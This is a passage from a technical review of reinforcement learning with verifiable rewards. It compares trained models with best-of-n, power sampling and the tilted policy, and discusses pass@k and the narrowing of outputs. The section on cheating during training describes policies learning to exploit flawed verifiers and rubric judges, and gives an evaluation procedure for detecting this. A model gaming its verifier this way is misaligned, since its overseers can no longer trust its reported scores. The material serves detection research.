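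*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that GRPO moves the model less than supervised fine-tuning does and causes less forgetting, but the correlation between KL and forgetting is only 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets. Both studies show that reinforcement learning drifts less than supervised fine-tuning, but not that it drifts as little as best-of-n.

### Power sampling

If training mostly brings out what the base model already does well, sampling from the base model more cleverly should give similar results. Karan and Du (2025) try this in *Reasoning with Sampling*, with no training, reward or verifier. They sample from the power distribution, which raises the base model's probability for each complete answer to a power α and renormalizes. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

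Lowering the sampling temperature differs from sampling from the power distribution because it sharpens each token's distribution separately and ignores what comes later. Suppose an answer can begin in two ways. The first beginning leads to one complete answer with probability 0.40, and the second leads to three, each with probability 0.20. At α = 2, the power distribution gives the beginnings weights of 0.40² = 0.16 and 3 × 0.20² = 0.12, so the first has a 57% chance of being sampled. Low-temperature sampling gives them weights of 0.40² = 0.16 and 0.60² = 0.36, so the first has only a 31% chance. The power distribution favours a beginning that leads to one very likely answer over one that leads to many less likely answers.

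*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) gives the exact size of this difference for any pair of next tokens. The difference depends on how spread out the possible continuations are, so an adjustment based only on the next token's probabilities cannot, in general, reproduce the power distribution.

Nobody can calculate the power distribution directly, because that would require adding up the probabilities of all possible answers. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two answers' probabilities:

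1. The program generates a block of 192 tokens from the base model at low temperature.
2. It picks a random position in the text so far and regenerates everything from there to the end of the block.
3. It compares the two versions' probabilities, raised to the power α, and corrects for how likely the generator was to propose each one. If the corrected ratio favours the new version, the program keeps it. Otherwise, it keeps the new version with a probability equal to the ratio.
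4. After ten such attempts, it moves on to the next block. Later attempts can still revise earlier blocks.

For answers of about 680 tokens, this generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. At a fixed block size, the multiple grows in proportion to answer length.

Karan and Du compared the method with GRPO on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The GRPO model had been trained on problems from the same source.

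| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling recovers about 86% of GRPO's gain over ordinary sampling. Low temperature alone recovers more than half, so a preference for likely tokens accounts for much of GRPO's gain here. The Phi result is weaker evidence about training in general, because that GRPO run hardly improved on the base model. On HumanEval's Python problems, the same run lowered Phi's score from 21.3% to 13.4%, while power sampling reached 73.2%.

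### How sharpening differs from tilting by reward

The power distribution is a tilted policy. Tomihari and Sato show that it maximizes the KL-regularized objective when the reward is the base model's log-probability of the answer, with α = 1 + 1/β, so an α of 4 corresponds to a β of 1/3.

The reward alone determines which answers become more likely. In the three-answer example, the best answer is also the rarest. Tilting by reward at β = 0.5 raises its probability from 1% to 26%. Sharpening by squaring the probabilities instead lowers it to 0.01% and gives the worst answer 99%. Tomihari and Sato prove that, in general, sharpening raises the true reward only to the extent that likely answers are also good.

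Sharpening also shifts probability towards the more common correct answers, whereas tilting by a verifier's verdict keeps their relative probabilities the same. Because sharpening doesn't use the verifier, it doesn't favour a rare trick that fools the verifier. Power sampling is therefore a useful control, since any gain it reproduces didn't require selection by the verifier.

### Later tests of power sampling

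Later work has made the method faster but has also found clear limits. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a sampler that regenerates text mainly where the model is uncertain. The paper reports a score of 75.8% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and, across its benchmarks, up to 12.6 times the speed of the original sampler.

*More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) uses the same idea to weight votes. It draws eight answers per problem and compares a vote weighted by likelihood, with α = 4, to an unweighted vote. The weighted vote did worse in all six settings on two of the three benchmarks, by between 1.8 and 18.5 percentage points. On the third, it helped two models and hurt one.

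Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison between power sampling and training. On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 18 to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning for three pairs of models. On the AIME problems, it did not consistently improve results, and for the 4-billion-parameter model the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%.

Part of the disagreement with Karan and Du arises because Zhang and colleagues measure gains relative to sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which already includes some sharpening. If we also measure Karan and Du's results relative to low-temperature sampling, power sampling recovers 61% and 70% of GRPO's gain for the two Qwen models. That is still far more than 18 to 27%, and differences between the models and the training runs may account for the rest of the gap.

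Zhang and colleagues then looked for what power sampling had missed. They generated each answer with the base model but substituted the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain on AIME problems. Substituting the base model's most likely token at the same kinds of position, after the trained model's usual opening, recovered only about half. Committing to the most likely token therefore wasn't enough, and the trained model's particular choices mattered.

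The results can't show whether a large enough best-of-n would have found the same choices. But they show that the gain on hard problems was more than sharpening by likelihood, at least with this sampler.

### How far verifier-trained models drift

KL measured over whole answers would be the natural way to compare models trained by RLVR with best-of-n, but such figures are hard to find. Researchers mostly report differences token by token. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) uses Jensen–Shannon divergence at this level instead of KL, partly because KL can be undefined when researchers keep only the most likely tokens. Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2 per token, so it can't be converted into an equivalent n.

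In the available measurements, much of the drift occurs early in the answer. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) gives the trained and base models the same preceding text, calculates the KL at each position, and finds that it is largest at the opening and falls sharply afterward. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) scores the same answers under both models. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and its trained version, the sum of the KL in both directions was 0.19 to 0.34 nats per token higher before the first complete calculation than during the calculations that followed.

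Changing only the opening of a response can produce some of the benefit of training. When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to begin with "Alright", it recovered 35% of the gain from training. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the study of cues finds that reinforcement learning adds little accuracy once the base model has the right opening. A large KL at the first few tokens may therefore come more from finding a useful opening than from selecting hard among finished answers.

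Small differences per token can add up to a large KL. The mixed answers in the substitution experiment averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is about 250 positions. If each contributed 0.1 nats, the total would be 25 nats, and the usual formula would give an equivalent n of about 200 billion. But on a problem that the base model solves 10% of the time, selection by a binary verifier can account for at most 2.3 of those nats.

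### Cheating learned during training

Evidence about cheating is more useful than KL here because it shows what the selection favoured. The most obvious measure is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, but it needs careful interpretation. Ordinary best-of-n leaves this share unchanged on any one prompt, but can raise it across a mixed set of prompts because harder prompts start to contribute accepted answers.

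Suppose a model solves half the prompts honestly in 5% of samples and the other half in 0.01%, and cheats in 0.1% of samples on both. Cheats make up 4% of accepted answers with one sample per prompt and 38% with best-of-1,000. If training produced the same rise, it would have done nothing that sampling can't do.

This complicates the results of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which a language model checks answers against a list of criteria. A panel of stronger judges reviewed the criteria that the verifier had newly credited during each stretch of training. With a weak verifier and medical questions, the panel rejected about 39% of these criteria at first and roughly 25 percentage points more by the end, for policies of three sizes. This aggregate increase could mean that the policies learned to exploit the verifier or that training moved on to criteria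 that are harder to genuinely satisfy.

A fall in correctness is stronger evidence. If the answers the verifier accepts on each prompt are correct more often than those it rejects, stronger selection raises correctness under both best-of-n and the tilted policy, even if many accepted answers are wrong. So if training raises the pass rate while correctness falls on the same prompts, it has probably changed which passing answers the policy gives, as well as how often it passes. The exception is a verifier that does worse than chance on some prompts, for instance because it rejects correct answers in an unfamiliar format.

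*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found such a fall in mathematics. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o scored sampled answers to 1,000 training questions as an independent check. When the reward came from a small fine-tuned verifier, the verifier's scores and GPT-4o's diverged after about 450 training iterations, and GPT-4o's dropped steeply toward the end. With the other verifiers, the scores stayed close. The compromised verifier had been accurate on fixed sets of answers, so its test accuracy did not predict the failure.

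*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports the same pattern in a language model, where the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell. It derives conditions under which gradient training causes this, and reverses the trend with a correction based on audits of some of the answers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses tasks where a program can compute the true reward exactly, so it doesn't depend on a fallible judge. Training on a flawed proxy produced less true reward than training on the exact reward in every replication, and the difference was statistically significant in most.

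None of these results compares training with best-of-n at the same pass rate. A direct test would count false passes for both methods on the same tasks, at several values of n and several training steps. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) comes closest, though it studies image generators. It compares one image from a model trained with GRPO against the best of 16 from the base model, using human labels for correctness. It also calculates how many images per prompt the base model would need to match one image from the trained model.

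Automated judges based on object detectors accepted a far larger share of the trained model's correct images than of the correct best-of-16 images. Training may have taught the model to draw objects in a way that detectors recognise easily. If so, the model adapted to the judge in a way that correctness alone doesn't reveal. But a vision-language model picked the best-of-16 images, so the two methods may not have applied the same selection pressure.

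### Testing a particular training run

An evaluator with access to both models can test whether a run went beyond what sampling reaches. The evaluator draws many answers from the reference model, perhaps 10,000 per test prompt, and checks each with the verifier. For each prompt, the fraction that pass is the reference success rate s, and a smaller sample from the trained model gives its success rate t. The equivalent n for that prompt is ln(1 − t)/ln(1 − s). If it is around 50 on most prompts, the pass rates are no evidence of unusually strong selection, however large the KL.

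The evaluator next measures the log ratio of each passing answer. Under best-of-n or a tilted policy with a binary verifier, every passing answer to a prompt has the same log ratio, ln(t/s). With s at 5% and t at 56%, that is 2.4 nats. A wide spread around this value shows that training has also made some passing answers more likely relative to others, though these answers may differ only in wording. The evaluator should check whether the answers with the highest ratios share a method or a trick.

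Next, the evaluator has people or a stricter verifier independently check the accepted answers, one prompt at a time. At a 5% success rate, the pool contains about 500 accepted answers. If 10 of them are false passes, the share is 2%, and pure selection would not change it. If 20 of 200 accepted answers from the trained model were false passes, a share of 10%, that would be strong evidence that training had favoured cheating more than best-of-n would at any n. The evaluator should also compare overall correctness, since a fall in correctness is harder to explain away than a change in the share of false passes.

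When a trick appears only in the trained model's answers, the pool of reference answers still puts an upper bound on how common it was before training. If none of 10,000 reference answers contains the trick, its original rate was probably below 0.03%. If the trained model now uses it 30% of the time, best-of-n would need at least 1,200 draws to match that, even if it returned the trick whenever it appeared. The evaluator should count instances of the same kind of trick rather than matches to its exact text, because the same trick can be worded in many ways. Testing on prompts left out of training shows whether the trick has spread.

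Finally, to make the comparison fair to sampling, the evaluator should repeat it with the base model at a low temperature, with power sampling, and with the trained model's usual opening. If the opening alone makes the base model cheat as often as the trained model, a change of prompt could have had the same effect as training. If none of these reproduces the cheating and the trick is missing from the pool, sampling from the untrained model would have been a poor way to predict the result of this run.

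## Testing whether training has narrowed a model's outputs

Training can raise a model's average score while removing correct answers that the model used to give occasionally. Someone who takes one answer per question wouldn't notice this loss, but sampling many answers and checking them with a verifier might solve fewer problems than before. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, partly because the common tests measure different things.

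### What the theory predicts

With a verifier that only accepts or rejects, the tilted policy multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β), so the success rate rises on every prompt that the reference policy sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Correct answers keep the same odds relative to one another, as they also do under best-of-n on any one prompt.

If a policy succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent samples succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. This probability, pass@k, rises with p for every k, so the tilted policy should have a higher pass@k than the reference policy. At β = 0.5, for example, a success rate of 1% becomes 6.9%, and pass@64 rises from 47% to 99%. Zhou (2026) points out in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that the exact KL-regularized optimum therefore can't explain a fall in pass@k. A fall is a sign that training has produced something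 other than the tilted policy.

The prediction stays the same without the KL penalty (β = 0). A policy with the highest possible average reward then passes every time on every training prompt it can solve at all, so its pass@k on those prompts is 100%.

The prediction that success rises on every prompt is most reliable for the prompts used in training. On new prompts, a fall in success may only mean that the effects of training transferred badly. Researchers also often test models at a temperature below 1, where the formula no longer guarantees a rise on every prompt, so a small fall there is weaker evidence than the same fall at the training temperature.

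A steady pass@k doesn't rule out narrowing, however. A policy that always gave the same correct solution to each problem would have a perfect pass@k but no variety.

### Estimating pass@k

Drawing k answers once and looking for a pass gives a noisy yes or no for each prompt. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use the standard estimator, which draws n answers, where n is at least k, and counts the number c that pass. It then calculates the share of all possible sets of k answers that include at least one pass:

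pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and C(n − c, k) is zero when fewer than k answers failed. The estimator is right on average, but substituting c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k underestimates pass@k on average. With one pass in 256 answers, the estimator gives a pass@128 of 50%, while the substitution gives 39%.

When k equals n, the estimator again records only whether any sample solved the problem, so the right-hand end of a pass@k curve is its noisiest part. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 256 tries on average. A run of 256 samples finds a solution 63% of the time, so two runs of the same model disagree about whether the problem is solvable 46% of the time. A list of problems that only one of two models solved will therefore contain some that are there only by chance.

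Choosing prompts badly can make training appear to have narrowed a model's outputs when it hasn't. If an evaluator keeps only the prompts that the base model solved in a set of samples, then scores the model on those same samples, it gets 100%. On prompts with a success rate of 1 in 256, the same model would get about 63% with 256 new samples. Zhou avoids this by sorting prompts with a separate set of base-model samples. He focuses mainly on boundary prompts, which the base model solves less than 10% of the time but has more than a 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 tries. Their success rates lie between about 0.2% and 10%. Losses at large k should mostly come from these prompts, because training rarely makes a model fail on easier ones, and the base model has little success to lose on harder ones.

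Lucky guesses inflate pass@k when k is large. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picks numbers at random has a 64% chance of solving a problem at least once in 1,024 tries. If training makes a model repeat one wrong number instead of guessing widely, pass@1,024 falls without any loss of mathematical ability.

This objection matters less when comparing the trained model with the tilted policy. A verifier that checks only the final number rewards lucky guesses and other correct answers equally, so the tilted policy would make both more common. If pass@k falls, the trained model has therefore departed from the tilted policy, even if every lost answer was a guess.

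Token limits can also distort the result. An answer cut off by the limit counts as a failure, so training can lower pass@k by making answers too long, or raise it by making them short enough to fit, without changing the quality of the reasoning.

### Measuring variety directly

Entropy is the average of −ln(probability) over a policy's answers, and it is higher when the policy spreads its probability more widely. It doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose a prompt has four equally likely correct answers with a total probability of 10%, and 900 equally likely wrong ones. Tilting the policy until it succeeds 90% of the time lowers its entropy from 6.6 to 2.3 nats and makes each correct answer nine times as likely. The theory predicts this drop in entropy, and here it doesn't mean the policy has lost any solutions.

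It also matters where researchers measure entropy, because a model's final answers can become less varied even as its wording becomes more varied. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that some trained models had higher average entropy per token than their base models but lower entropy over final answers.

Counting distinct solutions tests the other half of the prediction, that correct answers keep their relative odds. Suppose 70% of the reference policy's correct answers to a geometry problem use coordinates and 30% use similar triangles. A sample of five correct answers then includes both methods 83% of the time. If training raises the share of correct answers using coordinates to 97%, that chance drops to 14%, and pass@k doesn't measure this change. The comparison has to use equal numbers of correct answers from each model, because a model that succeeds more often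 supplies more answers to count. It also needs a rule for when two solutions are the same, and a language model or a person applying that rule will make mistakes.

Another test takes one answer to each of many prompts and measures how similar they are. It detects patterns that recur across prompts, such as the "Alright" opening that Zhang and colleagues found in a trained model. But it can miss narrowing on individual prompts, since a model that always gave the same answer to a given question could still give different answers to different questions.

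### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Yue and colleagues compared models trained by RLVR with their starting models on mathematics, code and problems with images. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, along with versions of each trained by GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems. They also tested two models that were strong on AIME problems, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. For code, they tested a 7-billion-parameter model and the 14-billion-parameter DeepCoder. For problems with images, they tested a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. They sampled up to 128 answers per problem on easier tests such as MATH500 and up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC23.

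The trained models were better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the trained models Oat-Zero and DAPO started with leads of almost 30 points but lost them as k increased.

Pass@k curves cross like this when training makes a model stop solving some problems and solve the rest more often. Suppose a base model solves every problem in a set 10% of the time, and the trained model solves 60% of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the others. The trained model's pass@1 is 54%, but its pass@k can't exceed 60%, while the base model's pass@k rises above 60% at k = 9.

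The lists of solved problems are consistent with this. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Among the 51 LiveCodeBench problems for which Yue and colleagues list results, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model did not.

The most relevant result for the tilted policy comes from a run that they trained themselves, without a KL penalty, because they tested it on its own training problems as well as on new ones:

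| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 2,000 training problems, pass@256 fell by 2.9 points, a net loss of about 58 problems, while pass@1 more than quadrupled. Poor transfer can't explain the drop, because the model had trained on these problems. The difference between the training temperature of 1 and the study's standard test temperature of 0.6 may account for part of it. But when Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of trained models until their entropy matched the base model's, they recovered only a little of the lost pass@k.

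The losses at k = 256 are small compared with the gains at k = 1, and some runs had no loss. In a comparison of six training methods, all six trained models beat the base model on MATH500 at k = 256, by between 0.2 and 1.2 points. Three of the six also beat it on the new problems in the table. The claim that base models consistently outperform trained models at large k is therefore too strong even for these experiments.

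To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed the problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, leaving 18 of 30. The base model had a sound derivation for five of the six hardest problems with a clear verdict, and the trained model for four of six. These samples are small, but the results on code offer some support. The curves crossed there too, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck.

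### Longer training and different starting points

*ProRL* (2025) replied that earlier runs had covered too few kinds of task and had stopped too early to discover anything new. According to Wu and colleagues, it started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, then trained it with GRPO for much longer than those runs, using a KL penalty and periodically resetting the reference policy. The resets let the tilt accumulate, but in theory the accumulated tilt still can't lower pass@k.

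Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on *ProRL*, tested its models with many samples per question, up to 16,384 on some puzzles. They classified 3,404 questions by whether the starting model, the trained model, both or neither had found a verified answer. The second version of the trained model solved 48 questions that the starting model had missed, and missed 175 that the starting model had solved. If the two models had the same success rates, chance would produce roughly equal numbers of gains and losses, so having more than three times as many losses as gains is good evidence of real losses.

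The results varied by task. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, an earlier version of the trained model succeeded 96% of the time with one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, and both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting puzzle, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model reached only 30% and the starting model 40%. On three other puzzles, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts, which supports *ProRL*'s claim for those tasks.

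Larger models trained by other teams lost much less. One model with 14 billion parameters gained 16 questions and lost 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Wu and colleagues found net losses for all eight trained models in their main comparison, though some of these losses were tiny.

Other work shows that the result depends on where training starts and on the task. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32, while reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested tool-using agents. On one category of tasks, the base agent was slightly better at k = 1 (36.3% against 33.5%), but the trained agent overtook it near k = 4 and led by 4 points at k = 64. Yue and colleagues found a crossover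 in the opposite direction.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) found that ordinary RLVR improved pass@k little at large k and sometimes lowered pass@256 below the base model's. After training with a curriculum that accounted for the base model's limits, the model could solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Counting such problems requires a control, because another 256 samples from the base model would probably solve some of them too.

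### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that pass@k gives base models too much credit for right answers reached by bad reasoning. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an answer only if the chain of thought, the reasoning written before it, is also correct. They calculate it with the same estimator as pass@k.

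By ordinary pass@k, Qwen2.5-32B caught up with and overtook DAPO-Qwen-32B, its trained version, as k grew, which matches what Yue and colleagues had found. By CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems came out after the base model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorized the solutions. The advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model also soon found correct solutions, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

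Wen and colleagues used a language model with 8 billion parameters to judge the reasoning. They ran it several times on each answer, reported results under lenient and strict voting rules, and checked some difficult cases by hand. But a larger k creates more chances for the judge to err, just as it creates more chances for lucky guesses. Suppose a model reaches the right number through bad reasoning in 1% of its samples, and the judge wrongly approves 2% of those. Over 1,024 samples, the model then has a 19% chance of getting credit for a problem it never properly solved. A judge trained to write tidy reasoning may also reject a base model's untidy but valid solutions.

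Their results also matter for the tilted policy, for reasons mostly unrelated to pass@k. Suppose 10% of a model's answers rest on sound reasoning, and that sound reasoning leads to the right number 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 10% of the time. Half of the answers that pass then rest on sound reasoning. Tilting can therefore raise the share with sound reasoning from 10% to at most 50%, which would require removing every failing answer.

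A fall in the variety of correct answers isn't always a loss, because training may be favouring sound solutions over lucky ones. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the average share of correct answers that had sound reasoning rose steadily, on both easy and hard training questions. Some of this rise may be because different questions contributed correct answers at different times. If it also occurred within individual questions, training departed from the tilted policy in this useful way.

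### Finishing, reliability and reach

In the preprint *What Outcome RL Buys* (October 2026), Yang asks how much of the usual gain comes from finishing answers within the token limit. The study compares 20 released models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to the models they were trained from, all of which already wrote long reasoning before answering. Each model gave eight answers to each physics or mathematics problem, under several token limits.

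Yang divides the change in pass@1 into three parts that add up exactly. One part, finishing, is the change from completing more or fewer answers within the limit. Another, reliability, is the change from being right more often once an answer is complete. For example, suppose the starting model completes 60% of its answers and gets 70% of those right, for a score of 42%, while the trained model completes 90% and gets 75% of those right, for a score of 67.5%. Finishing accounts for 0.3 × 0.75, or 22.5 points of the gain, and reliability for 0.6 × 0.05, or 3 points.

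The third part, reach, covers problems on which the starting model completed all eight answers and got every one wrong. It is the trained model's score on those problems, minus the starting model's score on problems that the trained model got wrong eight times. The subtraction is a control for chance, because either model can miss a problem eight times by bad luck. (The other two parts are calculated without the problems that the starting model got wrong eight times.)

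Under limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing answers within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. Much of that gain disappeared when the starting models were given more tokens. On problems where training had helped under the 4,000-token limit, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%, but with 64,000 tokens the starting models reached 80%. A model that has only learned to write shorter answers can therefore appear to have learned to reason better. Yang recommends comparing models at or above the token limit used in training and reporting how many answers each model completes.

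Sixteen of the 20 models trained under limits that rarely cut off their starting models. In physics, reliability rose for all 16, by 3.2 points on average, while finishing contributed 0.2 points. Reach added little on any of the four problem sets, at most 2.1 points.

Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem, and 5 of them (3.5%) held up. For 121 of the cases, Yang sampled more answers as part of the check. The starting model solved 87 of these problems when given 56 more tries, 22 cases were no longer one-sided when both models answered again, and 9 differed only in the form of the answer. That left three real cases, and reading the other 23 without further sampling added two more.

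The study provides little evidence about pass@k at large k because it used only eight samples for most problems. A model that solves a problem 8% of the time will fail all eight attempts about half the time. The average gain in physics was also only about 4.6 points, so even a policy that raised the odds of success equally on every problem would have shown little reach. The small reach is evidence against large new abilities in these models but not against the tilted policy.

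The definition of reach may also leave out some real discoveries. If the starting model never got a problem right but failed to complete one of its eight answers, Yang counts any improvement as finishing or reliability. Such problems made up about a tenth of the gain for models whose starting point usually finished its answers, and about a third for the others. Counting them as unsolved would raise reach above 2 points for only one model, the second version of *ProRL*, to 6.7. A strict answer checker probably inflated reliability. In a sample of 40 problems where training had helped, 12 of the improvements were due to the form of the answer or to grading.

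Yang's counts suggest that training narrowed the models' outputs only slightly, if at all. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, only the trained model solved a physics problem in 392 cases, and only the starting model did in 457. The trained models solved 83% of what their starting models solved, and the starting models solved 85% of what the trained models solved.

### A trained model that stayed ahead

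In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write formal specifications, which state in the programming language Lean what a program's output must satisfy. They fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on 19,500 examples, then applied reinforcement learning. To compute the reward, they compiled each specification, ran it on test cases and asked language models to judge it, giving partial credit for passing some of the stages.

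On 300 held-out problems, the model trained with reinforcement learning (RL) solved 96.3% within 256 samples, and the fine-tuned model it started from solved 85.7%. The RL model reached 88.2% with only eight samples. Within 256 samples, only the RL model solved 33 of the problems, only the fine-tuned model solved one, and both failed on ten. Chance does not plausibly explain a 33-to-one split.

The fine-tuned model was still improving at k = 256, where its deficit was 10.6 points, down from 13.0 at k = 128. But its gain from each doubling of k fell from 5.8 points to 4.3 and then 2.7. If each further doubling added two thirds as much as the one before, the fine-tuned model would level off near 91%. This is only a rough estimate, because a few very rare successes could easily break the pattern.

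Several features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to other models. The baseline is the fine-tuned model, not the original Qwen model, so the comparison measures only what reinforcement learning added. Whether an answer passes also depends partly on the judgment of language models. Experts reviewed 100 accepted specifications and confirmed 90. At k = 256, a single wrongly accepted answer is enough to count a problem as solved.

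The tilted policy would also stay ahead at k = 256, so the AUXSPEC result does not prove that training created abilities the starting model lacked. A complete pass earned the highest reward, so tilting raises its probability on every problem. If the fine-tuned model fails all 256 times, its success rate is probably below about 1.2%, and tilting can greatly increase a rate of that size. The result therefore fits the theory better than the falls that Yue and colleagues found. Together, the two studies show that narrowing at large k is common in RLVR but not inevitable.

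### Training on human preferences

The prediction that pass@k never falls doesn't apply to models trained on human preferences, because a reward model gives graded scores. Both the tilted policy and best-of-n then favour the kinds of answer that score highest, so some variety would be lost even if training reached its target exactly.

Suppose a model writes rhymed and unrhymed poems equally often, and rhymed poems score half a standard deviation higher on average. The spread of scores is the same within each kind. At a β of 0.4 standard deviations, the tilted policy writes rhymed poems 78% of the time, with a KL of about 3.3 nats. At half that β, the share is 92%. If a trained model had the same KL of 3.3 nats but rhymed 99% of the time, it would have narrowed more than optimizing its objective requires.

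The classic experiment is in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), who compared models before and after reinforcement learning on summarization and instruction following. After reinforcement learning, the models handled inputs unlike their training data better, but by several measures their outputs were much less varied than those of the supervised models. The study measured variety among answers to one prompt separately from variety across prompts. This distinction is still useful because a model can lose one kind of variety without losing the other.

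In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) later found similar losses where variety matters. Base models did better than their aligned versions at tasks such as producing random numbers and writing original poetry. Alignment included both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested models on the kind of open-ended questions people ask chat models. Individual models repeated themselves, and models from different developers gave strikingly similar answers. Tests on a single model would miss the similarity between models, which may come from shared pretraining data as well as from preference training. Comparing finished models can't separate these two causes.

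To test whether preference training narrowed a model more than selection would, an evaluator needs the checkpoint from just before that training. The evaluator can run best-of-n on the checkpoint with the same reward model, choose the n that matches the trained model's average reward, and collect several winners for each prompt. If the trained model's answers are about as varied as the winners, selection for reward is enough to explain the lost variety. If they are clearly less varied, training removed more variety than it needed to in order to reach that reward.

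## Finding why outputs narrow and choosing a remedy

With an accept/reject verifier, a model that has lost correct answers must have departed from its target, the tilted policy. Common possible causes are the update rule, the small number of answers used in each update, and the limits that training places on individual tokens. With graded rewards, the target itself may be the cause. A remedy for one cause can fail to fix the others, so it helps to know which one is responsible.

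### A target that is already narrow

GX-Chen and colleagues blame lost variety on the target itself, whichever algorithm does the optimizing.

The argument is sound for graded rewards. At β = 0.001, their example of a weak penalty, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by e^10, or about 22,000. A reward model rarely gives two essays exactly the same score, so the target distribution puts nearly all its probability on one essay. A better optimizer would only reach that distribution faster.

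When correct answers earn equal rewards, the target keeps their relative probabilities from the reference policy and makes all of them more likely. This explains why training doesn't broaden a model's answers, but not why a trained model stops giving answers that its base model gave.

To test for a narrow target, an evaluator can draw answers from the reference policy, weight each by exp(reward/β) and measure how varied the weighted sample is. If it is about as varied as the trained model's output, the target is enough to explain the loss of variety. The surviving answers should also be the highest-scoring ones, even if the reference policy rarely produced them.

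### An update rule that favours common answers

Suppose a policy can give three answers to a prompt. Two are correct, with probabilities 0.04 and 0.01, and the third is wrong, with probability 0.95. The policy stores one adjustable score z per answer and gives each answer a probability p proportional to exp(z). The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for the wrong one, there is no KL penalty, and training follows the exact policy gradient in very small steps.

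The gradient raises each correct answer's score at a rate of p × (1 − s), where p is the answer's current probability and s is the current success rate. The common correct answer's score therefore rises four times as fast as the rare one's at first, and this ratio grows as the common answer becomes more common.

A conserved quantity gives the size of the effect. For each correct answer, exp(−z) falls at a rate of exp(−z) × p × (1 − s). Since p is exp(z) divided by a sum that is the same for all answers, exp(z) cancels, and the two inverse exponentials fall at the same rate. Their difference stays fixed. If the scores start as the logarithms of the probabilities, the inverse exponentials start at 25 and 100, with a difference of 75. By the time 97% of answers are correct, they have fallen to 1.04 and 76.04, so the odds between the correct answers have gone from 4:1 to 73:1. (The sum of the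 three scores is also constant, which fixes the success rate at each point.)

| Success rate | Odds between correct answers | Probability of the rare correct answer | Same, under the tilted policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4:1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 14:1 | 3.4% | 10.0% |
| 90% | 39:1 | 2.3% | 18.0% |
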